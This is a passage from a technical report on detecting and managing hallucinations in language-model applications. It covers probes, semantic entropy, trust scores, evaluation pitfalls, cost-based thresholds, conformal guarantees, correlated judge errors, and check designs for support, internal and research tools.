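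Training probes on short trivia answers would take fewer resources, but probes trained that way scored about 10 percentage points lower in AUROC on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Obeso and colleagues also warn that a probe can miss a false connection between real things. The legal answer that cited *Miranda v. Arizona* for a right to same-sex marriage referred to a real case and a real right, so it contained no invented name for a probe to detect.

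An operator can attach a probe only to a model whose activations it can read, usually an open model running on its own computers or a rented server. To check a closed model's answers, the operator could have an open model read them, as some detectors for document-based answers do, and probe the open model. Obeso and colleagues found that probing a second model in this way typically lowered AUROC by only 2 to 4 points, but they tested only open models.

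It is unclear how much an operator loses without access to activations. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that studies often compare activations with weak alternatives. When they added activations to a strong detector that already combined the signals available from a model's output, AUROC rose by only about 0.4 percentage points on open-ended questions and 3.9 on multiple-choice ones. Obeso and colleagues found larger gains, but in comparisons with single measures such as semantic entropy, and on long answers, where one score for the whole reply is less useful.

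### Commercial trust scores

Some companies sell scoring tools that work with any model. NVIDIA's *Prevent LLM Hallucinations with the Cleanlab Trustworthy Language Model* describes one from Cleanlab that uses uncertainty estimates to rate each reply from 0 to 1. In the example, a shop's support assistant sends replies that score at least 0.7 and passes the rest to a person.

A customer asks whether nose rings are returnable, and the assistant replies that they aren't. The shop's policy excludes earrings but doesn't mention nose rings. The reply scores 0.58, so the customer doesn't see it. That is sensible, because an employee should decide.

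Another customer asks about a refund for a disappointing purchase, and the reply scores 0.92. It includes the conditions that the item must be unused and that final sales may not qualify, but it leaves out the policy's 30-day limit, so a high score doesn't rule out an omission.

NVIDIA doesn't report the score's recall or false alarm rate, and three chosen examples are no substitute for those rates. The examples also include a policy document, so we can learn little from them about how the score performs when there is no source.

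The methods need different kinds of access to the model:

| Method | Extra answers needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | about 10 | Text only |
| Semantic entropy, standard version | about 10 | Word probabilities |
| Villani and colleagues' score | none | Word probabilities |
| Probe on the answering model | none | Activations |
| Cleanlab's trust score | not stated | Text only |

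### Detectors that benefited from the scoring

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies decided this with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A common rule treats any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination.

This rule wrongly penalizes full sentences. Suppose the question is which country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal." The reply "Fado is the national music of Portugal" is correct, but only one of its seven words matches, so its ROUGE score is 0.25 and the rule labels it a hallucination.

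*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-evaluated six detectors using an LLM judge in place of ROUGE. To validate the judge, three people labeled each of 200 answers. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge and ROUGE disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong or refusals, compared with 74% for the judge. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers and refusals. The table shows how replacing ROUGE with the judge affected three detectors' average AUROC for Mistral 7B, a small open model.

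| Detector | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's words were) | 74% | 57% |
| Eigenscore (how much activations vary between answers) | 82% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 78% | 71% |

Semantic entropy was the most robust detector, and its score barely changed with Llama 3.1 8B. The largest drop for any detector was from 85% to 58%, on one set of questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but only by dividing the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is about 31%.

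Answer length explains much of the problem. Long answers nearly always get low ROUGE scores, whether or not they are true, so a detector that reacts mainly to length appears to detect hallucinations. Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so length is a real clue. When the models were given five example answers first, the average length of their repeated answers had an AUROC of 71% to 72%, against 73% to 77% for semantic entropy. An operator testing a commercial detector should therefore check that it does better than answer length alone.

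Test questions can give away the answer in other ways. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested 22 detectors and found that four of six popular datasets put the answer text in the model's input. On one of these, their own probe scored 96%, but only 62% when the model wrote its answers freely. When the researchers controlled for this problem, most detectors performed close to chance.

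The main exceptions were probes trained on labeled answers, which scored about 91% on HaluBench. That score may also be too favorable, because many of HaluBench's errors are artificial and a simple comparison of wording scored 77%. On RAGTruth, the same probes did no better than guessing, although the detector that read a separate model's activations had scored 81% to 84% there. Results for probes depend heavily on how researchers build and test them.

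### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Generating repeated answers is then more expensive, since each may take thousands of words. The repeated answers may also be less informative, because the model can generate and discard several possibilities within one attempt.

Asking the model how confident it is takes less computation. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares this stated confidence with agreement between repeated answers for three open reasoning models, and also averages the two signals. If two attempts agree and report 90% and 80% confidence, agreement is 100% and average confidence is 85%, so the combined score is 92.5%. The table shows AUROC.

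| Subject | Agreement, 8 attempts | Stated confidence, 8 attempts | Both, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 79% | 81% | 84% |
| Science, health and economics | 76% | 78% | 80% |
| Humanities, law and business | 71% | 73% | 75% |
| Law only | 67% | 59% | 65% |

On average, two attempts with both signals worked better than eight attempts with either signal alone. Law was the weakest subject, reaching only 68% even with eight attempts and both signals.

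The reasoning also contains clues. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) counts hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me verify," then divides the number of hedges by the number of checks plus one. Six hedges and two checks give a ratio of 2, while six hedges and five checks give 1. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model then checks its work. The method combines this ratio with the model's stated confidence.

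The combined score had an average AUROC of 79% across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Semantic entropy scored 74% at ten times the cost. When the reasoning contained no hedges, the answer was right 96% of the time. The reasoning had no hedges in about half of Claude's and Grok's answers but in under 1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, so an operator has to test the method on its own model. For these three models, the method used the providers' reasoning summaries, so it doesn't need activations or word probabilities.

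Pandey and colleagues also tested a version that declines to answer when the score is too low. It answered 71% of questions with about 90% accuracy, 9 points higher than without abstention. For 1,000 questions, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Answered | Declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 637 | 168 | 805 |
| Wrong answers | 73 | 122 | 195 |
| Total | 710 | 290 | 1,000 |

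The method therefore prevented about 63% of the wrong answers, but it also prevented 21% of the right ones. Users of a general assistant might find that many refusals annoying.

All of these questions were multiple-choice, as were most of Del and colleagues'. The results may not carry over to open questions, where a model can invent a name rather than choose from a list. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks activations while the model reasons, which isn't possible with models available only through a provider's interface.

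### Errors that a model repeats

These methods are still weakest when a model is consistently wrong. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that detectors "detect consistency, not correctness." *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tested four models on three sets of questions and found that errors a model confidently repeated were harder to detect than other errors. The questions that caused these errors varied by model, so an operator can't reuse a list of risky questions after switching models.

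In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) measured how common persistent errors are in two small open models. They reworded each question up to 30 times without adding hints, and varied the instructions and the randomness. For 62% of the questions the models had got wrong, at least one variation produced the right answer. For 36%, none did, and the models never expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues call this second group "confabulations," a word Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary.

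When some variations included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the persistent group shrank from 36% to 4%, mostly because the model now admitted uncertainty in at least one variation. Asking again with permission to decline is therefore a useful check that needs only the model's text output. Detectors based on uncertainty missed half the errors in the remaining 4%. Methods that used activations did better on persistent errors than those that relied on the model's wording.

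In this study, a persistent error can involve different wrong answers. If a model gives a different wrong year for the bridge each time, its answers have high semantic entropy. The method fails completely only when the model keeps giving the same wrong year.

### Where these checks are useful

Uncertainty scores are good for deciding which answers people should review. If a team can read 50 of 1,000 answers a day, it will usually find more errors among the 50 with the highest entropy than among 50 random ones. The team still needs to read some low-entropy answers, because entropy is low when the model repeats the same wrong answer each time it is asked.

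A high score can also trigger a search. A false alarm then adds only a few seconds and a small expense, and the search may find a document that the software can compare with the answer. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, methods that added outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, and methods without it corrected almost none.

A wrong score does more harm when the system abstains, because the user loses a good answer. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping Llama 3.3 70B as soon as their probe flagged a word. On a set of difficult factual questions, the model normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half the correct answers. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with withholding a correct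 one.

These checks work poorly for rules and policies. Many shops accept returns for 30 days, so a support chatbot without the shop's policy page might answer "30 days" ten times out of ten. The entropy would be 0, even if this shop allows only 14 days. Agreement suggests that an answer is common in the training data, which is little evidence of what one company has decided.

The one-device rule that Cursor's bot invented might have passed for the same reason. The bot gave the rule to several customers, so asking it the same question ten times might well have produced ten similar replies.

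High entropy can still help staff find a problem in the documents. If the shop's search index contains both the old 30-day page and the new 14-day page, the chatbot may give each answer about half the time. An employee who investigates the disagreement can find and delete the old page.

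## Choosing and combining checks by the cost of an error

The most useful check for an application depends on how its answers usually go wrong and what evidence is available.

| Use | Main failure | Evidence available | Best check | When it runs | What happens on a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Invented policy, false account of a refund | Policy pages, tool responses | Require a source for policies, compare refunds with tool responses | Before sending | A person takes over |
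| Internal knowledge tool | Outdated or insufficient document | Dated company documents | Remove old versions, then test whether the passages contain the answer | Before writing | Search once more, then abstain |
| Research assistant | Invented or garbled reference | Web pages, publication databases | Look up each reference and compare its details | Before delivery | Correct or replace the reference |
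| Legal research | Real case that doesn't support the claim | Court decisions, citator | Compare each claim with the decision and later rulings | Before delivery | Mark the sentence for the lawyer |
| Clinical notes | Missing or invented fact | Recording of the visit | Compare note and transcript in both directions | Before signing | Show the doctor the relevant words |
| Answers without sources | Confident false fact | The model's own uncertainty | Uncertainty score | While or just after writing | Search for a source, or abstain |

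The application acts when an answer's probability of being wrong passes a threshold, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The table doesn't give this threshold.

### When to act on a flag

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong. The application might intervene by blocking the answer, passing it to a person or searching again. Let *F* be the cost of intervening when the answer is correct, and *M* the extra cost of letting a wrong answer through instead of catching it.

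If the application acts, it wastes *F* whenever the answer was sound, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it lets the answer through, the expected cost is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The costs below are invented.

| Use | What acting involves | *F* | *M* | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | An employee takes over | $5 | $200 | 2.4% |
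| Internal tool | The user reads the source page | $0.50 | $5 | 9.1% |
| Research report | Software checks a reference again | $0.10 | $50 | 0.2% |

The research report has the lowest threshold, even though a wrong answer costs more in support, because checking a reference again costs so little.

*Removable Defects* (2026) credits this rule to C. Chow's work from 1957 and 1970 and describes the threshold as "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant." *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses the same formula to decide which computer security alerts to escalate.

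The check from the start of the report catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones. When 2% of answers are wrong, a flagged answer has a 27% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 0.21% chance. The support chatbot should therefore act on flags and send unflagged answers. Without the check, 10,000 answers would contain 200 errors costing $40,000. With it, 20 missed errors would cost $4,000 and 490 false alarms would cost $2,450, for a total of $6,450.

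The internal tool should also act on flags, but only while errors are fairly common. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.5%, a flagged answer would have an 8.3% chance of being wrong, which is below the tool's 9.1% threshold, so it would be better to ignore the flags. In the research report, even references that pass the check have a chance of error slightly above the 0.2% threshold, so a second check on all of them is just about worthwhile.

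A false alarm rate that sounds reasonable can still be too high. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. One caught 88% of failures with a 7.25% false alarm rate, but the interruptions would have been worthwhile only if that rate had been below about 1%.

The rule also depends on acting to fix the error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model compared each claim with the guidelines, and the software rewrote any claim that seemed to contradict them. Of the 606 flagged claims, only 284 were real hallucinations, and the checking model was wrong about 235. Few errors remained in the final answers, but the rewriting had introduced 35% of them.

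If acting fixes only a share *s* of wrong answers, the threshold becomes *F* / (*F* + *sM*). For the support chatbot, the threshold rises from 2.4% to 4.8% if employees fix half the errors. Automatic rewriting can also damage correct answers, which raises *F*.

### Calibrated probabilities

The cost rule works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the answers with a score of 0.10 are wrong. A detector can rank answers well without being calibrated. *HalluScan* (2026) describes one that ranked answers second best among the methods tested. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, but 39% to 69% of those answers contained hallucinations. An internal tool that treated a score of 0.05 as a 5% risk would have let such answers through.

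Newer judges are also overconfident. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Four of the five decision models were only mildly overconfident. Calibration depended more on the dataset than on the decision model, so a vendor's calibration on its own data may not hold on other data.

An operator can calibrate a detector by grouping labeled answers with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of its group that people found to be wrong. But it takes many labels to tell whether a group's error rate is above a low threshold. If 10 of 400 answers in a group are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2.5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 4.5%. This estimate isn't precise enough to tell whether the group is above the support chatbot's threshold.

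The operator also has to repeat this after changing the model. *HALT* (2026), which detects hallucinations from word probabilities, trains a separate detector for each model because the relation between confidence and accuracy differs between models.

### Guaranteed error rates

A team can also use labeled answers to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate, even if the scores aren't calibrated. This is a simple form of conformal prediction. Suppose the team has 600 known hallucinations and picks a threshold that about 95% of their scores exceed. A new hallucination of the same kind then has about a 95% chance of being flagged.

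Sinha did this with a detector based mostly on embeddings. It caught about 95% of hallucinations, as intended, but it also flagged every sound answer in one dataset, 88% in another and 50% in a third. A guarantee of high recall isn't useful if the detector can't distinguish hallucinations from sound answers.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) instead uses sound answers to limit the false alarm rate. This saves reviewers time but doesn't guarantee that the detector catches many hallucinations.

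For most operators, the more useful guarantee is a limit on the error rate among answers that users see. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this on competition mathematics in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*. One check has a model solve the problem again and compares the two answers. The new answer matched 80% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answer was correct worked much worse, because the model approved 73% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones.

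Lee and colleagues combined such checks into 23 rules. One rule releases an answer once three new solutions agree with it and withholds it once three disagree. They used labeled answers to find a rule with an error rate reliably below 1.5%. In 15 tests, the chosen rules released 76% of answers on average and kept the error rate below 1.5% every time. Without filtering, 4.3% of the answers were wrong.

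Trying many rules makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so each must meet a stricter standard. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, a single rule with a 1.5% limit needs about 200 released answers without an error. With 23 rules, each needs about 406. When the team had to choose its set of rules using separate problems, it could certify a rule in only 10 of 20 attempts. Mathematics is also a favorable case, since software can easily check whether two answers match.

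All these guarantees require the labeled answers and the live ones to be exchangeable (roughly, drawn from the same mix of cases). A new model, product or group of users can break this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) proposes a way to adjust the threshold when the mix of users changes. *SCOPE* (2026) limits errors among the verdicts that an LLM judge is confident enough to give, but its proof also assumes exchangeability.

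Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. Their software deletes doubtful claims from answers, using a threshold meant to ensure that a target share of answers, such as 90%, contain only true claims. When they set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to another model's, the share could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell short when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Including false claims in the labeled data helped, but left more answers empty. An empty answer counts as factual, so an operator should also report how many answers still contain something useful.

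Repeated attempts can also break the assumption. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) examined systems that generate several solutions and keep the one that scores highest on a check. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of candidates. A support chatbot that rewrites a reply until it passes has a similar problem. In the paper, setting the threshold on answers selected in the same way restored the guarantee, but with 32 candidates, the system accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main tests.

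### Whether two checks miss the same answers

If two checks each miss 20% of hallucinations and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same hallucinations, they still miss 20%.

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a product from the vendor FlowX.AI that has six layers of protection. They calculate the share of errors that gets through by multiplying the layers' miss rates, which is correct only if the misses are independent. They do try to make the layers different, for example by adding checks that don't use a language model.

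Misses are often only partly independent. If each check misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *c*, together they miss

*m*² + *cm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and *c* at 0.39, that is about 10%.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one short text followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to a groundedness check. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only about two independent ones. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On another dataset, the vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli chose many cases on which people disagree, so the judges would probably make fewer errors on ordinary answers.

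Other studies found similar overlap in errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared judges that grade text against written criteria. When the decision model Jev was most confident but wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

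*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a judge from a different developer should therefore help somewhat, but two highly accurate models may still make the same mistakes.

Two judges can look fairly independent in their overall errors but still miss many of the same hallucinations. In Liu and colleagues' test of GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity Decider on RAGTruth, both judges were wrong on only 13% of the answers that either misjudged. But most of GPT-6 Sol's mistakes were false alarms and most of Perplexity Decider's were misses, and a false alarm and a miss cannot occur on the same answer. The published rates imply that Perplexity Decider missed at least about 80% of the hallucinations that GPT-6 Sol missed, compared with about 32% if their misses were independent. Adding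 Perplexity Decider to GPT-6 Sol would therefore catch few extra hallucinations.

Checks that use different evidence are a better bet. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives them a high probability:

| | Answer varies | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Repeated questions or a judge | An independent judge |
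| **Low probability** | Repeated questions, word probabilities or a judge | Word probabilities or a judge |

Each cell lists the methods that should be able to detect the error. In practice, two kinds of detector disagreed on 4% to 57% of the hallucinations, depending on the model and the questions. On unanswerable questions, all three kinds performed close to chance. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions beforehand and declining to answer them.

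For a support chatbot, the best check to combine with an LLM judge is probably ordinary code that compares the reply with the refund record. If the judge misreads a sentence, the code can still detect that no refund exists. An operator can measure how often both checks miss the same error by running them on the same set of known hallucinations.

Each additional check adds false alarms. Requiring two checks to both flag an answer reduces false alarms but lets more errors through, as in DoorDash's two-stage check.

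### A design for a support chatbot

The chatbot's traces should contain the conversation, the passages and their versions, every tool call and response, the check results and the model versions. The company should keep records of replies about refunds and policies for as long as a customer might make a claim. Moffatt was still writing to Air Canada three months after its chatbot's mistake.

Before a release, the team should run test questions whose expected answers come from someone who knows the current policies. Some questions should have no answer in the documents, and simulated refunds should sometimes fail. Running each test several times can catch more hallucinations. Masimov and colleagues found 36% to 41% of known hallucinations in a single run and 71% to 80% in three runs combined.

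A new version can then answer a tenth of live conversations, as Răduță and colleagues suggest, with an automatic switch back to the old version if quality falls. With 1,000 trial replies a day, a day of flags might not reliably show the error rate doubling from 2% to 4%, but a week of flags would.

In live use, code should compare every link and refund amount with the trace. An LLM judge should check every reply that mentions a policy, a deadline or a payment, and a person should take over if a reply fails either check. For other replies, checking a sample afterward is enough.

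People should review a random sample of unflagged replies as well as the flagged ones. If they find no errors in a sample of 300, the error rate among unflagged replies is probably below 1%.

After one confirmed case of an invented policy, the chatbot should stop writing its own answers on that subject. It can use a prewritten reply until the team finds the cause. If the judge or the refund system stops responding, policy and payment questions should go to a person, because an unchecked reply can look just like one that passed.

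### A design for an internal knowledge tool

The traces should list the search results separately from the passages the model received, and give each document's version and validity dates. They should also record searches that returned no results, because these show which documents are missing.

The test set should include questions about rules that recently changed, rules that differ by country, and questions that the documents can't answer. The team should measure unnecessary refusals as well as unsupported claims.

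For each question, software should remove superseded documents and test whether the remaining passages contain the answer. If they don't, the tool can search once more and, if that also fails, reply that it found no answer in documents up to a certain date. With a 9.1% threshold, the tool can show the employee a slightly doubtful answer with a warning beside the exact passage. If a payroll or tax mistake costs $500, the tool should prompt the employee to read the source whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.1%.

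Reviewers should sample answers that employees accepted, with some from every major subject.

If someone finds an outdated document in the index, this tool should stop answering questions on that subject until someone replaces the document. Staff can then use the traces to find and correct every earlier answer that relied on the outdated document. If the index stops updating, the tool should also stop answering questions about current rules.

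### A design for a research assistant

The assistant should save the address, date and relevant passage of every page it opens, and store each reference in separate fields. It should also record which passage supports each important claim.

The release tests should include recent publications, which some checkers wrongly flag, and real sources attached to claims they don't support.

Before delivery, code should confirm that the assistant opened each cited page and that each reference matches a publication record. An LLM judge can then compare each claim with the saved passage. A reference has to pass both checks because they catch different errors. The assistant should replace or remove references that fail and mark any that remain uncertain as unverified.

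People should read some complete reports, since a report can have perfect references and still leave out the main evidence against its conclusion.

The assistant should hold a report if an unusual number of references fail. Suppose reports with 100 references average 6.7 flags. If errors were independent, fewer than one such report in 200 would have 15 or more flags by chance. That many flags would more likely mean that the assistant had copied a bad source list or that a database was down, and replacing references one at a time would not fix either problem.

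### Where the cost rule can mislead

The costs are guesses, but rough guesses are often good enough. With the check in the support example, acting on flags and sending everything else is the cheapest policy for any *M* between about $14 and $2,300, so the company doesn't need to know whether a false promise costs $100 or $400. But the estimate needs to include other people's losses. A scribe vendor that counted only its own costs would set *M* far too low for a missed allergy.

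Too many alerts can also make reviewers careless, and a low detection threshold adds to their work. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a detector with a threshold of 0.30 caught 84% of hallucinations, but about 1,380 of its 2,390 flags were false. In the support example, 38 of the 200 errors would reach customers if reviewers recognized 90% of the errors among flagged answers, but 110 would if tired reviewers recognized only half.

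A company can rank flags by expected loss instead of by probability. A 5% chance of falsely promising a $200 refund has an expected loss of $10. For a 40% chance of a $10 mistake, the expected loss is $4, so reviewers should check the refund first. The company can also add known errors to the queue now and then to measure how many the reviewers catch.

Blocking answers can do more harm than good, because users may give up on a tool that keeps refusing. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a blocking check meant to stop AI rewrites from turning hearsay into fact. On 4,800 generated sentences, the check blocked 37.5% of those that all three human annotators considered free of errors. This was partly because it was designed for a system's saved notes, where leaving out "according to the AP" is harmful, while in a news summary the omission is normal. The same check can therefore need different settings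 in different applications.

An application can often try a cheaper step before blocking an answer. Suppose another search costs two cents and fixes a tenth of wrong support answers. With *M* at $200, the search is worth trying whenever the chance of an error exceeds 0.1%. The chatbot can then use the $5 handover only for answers that remain doubtful.

The hardest problem is that a team may concentrate on the errors its checks can count. A chatbot's flag rate can fall while its answers leave out more exceptions, because ordinary groundedness checks don't detect omissions. Counting flagged claims also misses errors in the claims that a check accepts. Masimov and colleagues had a doctor review 100 claims that their software had accepted, without telling the doctor the software's verdicts. They estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%.

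Some reviewers should therefore read complete conversations without a checklist, and the team can turn recurring problems into tests, as DoorDash did.
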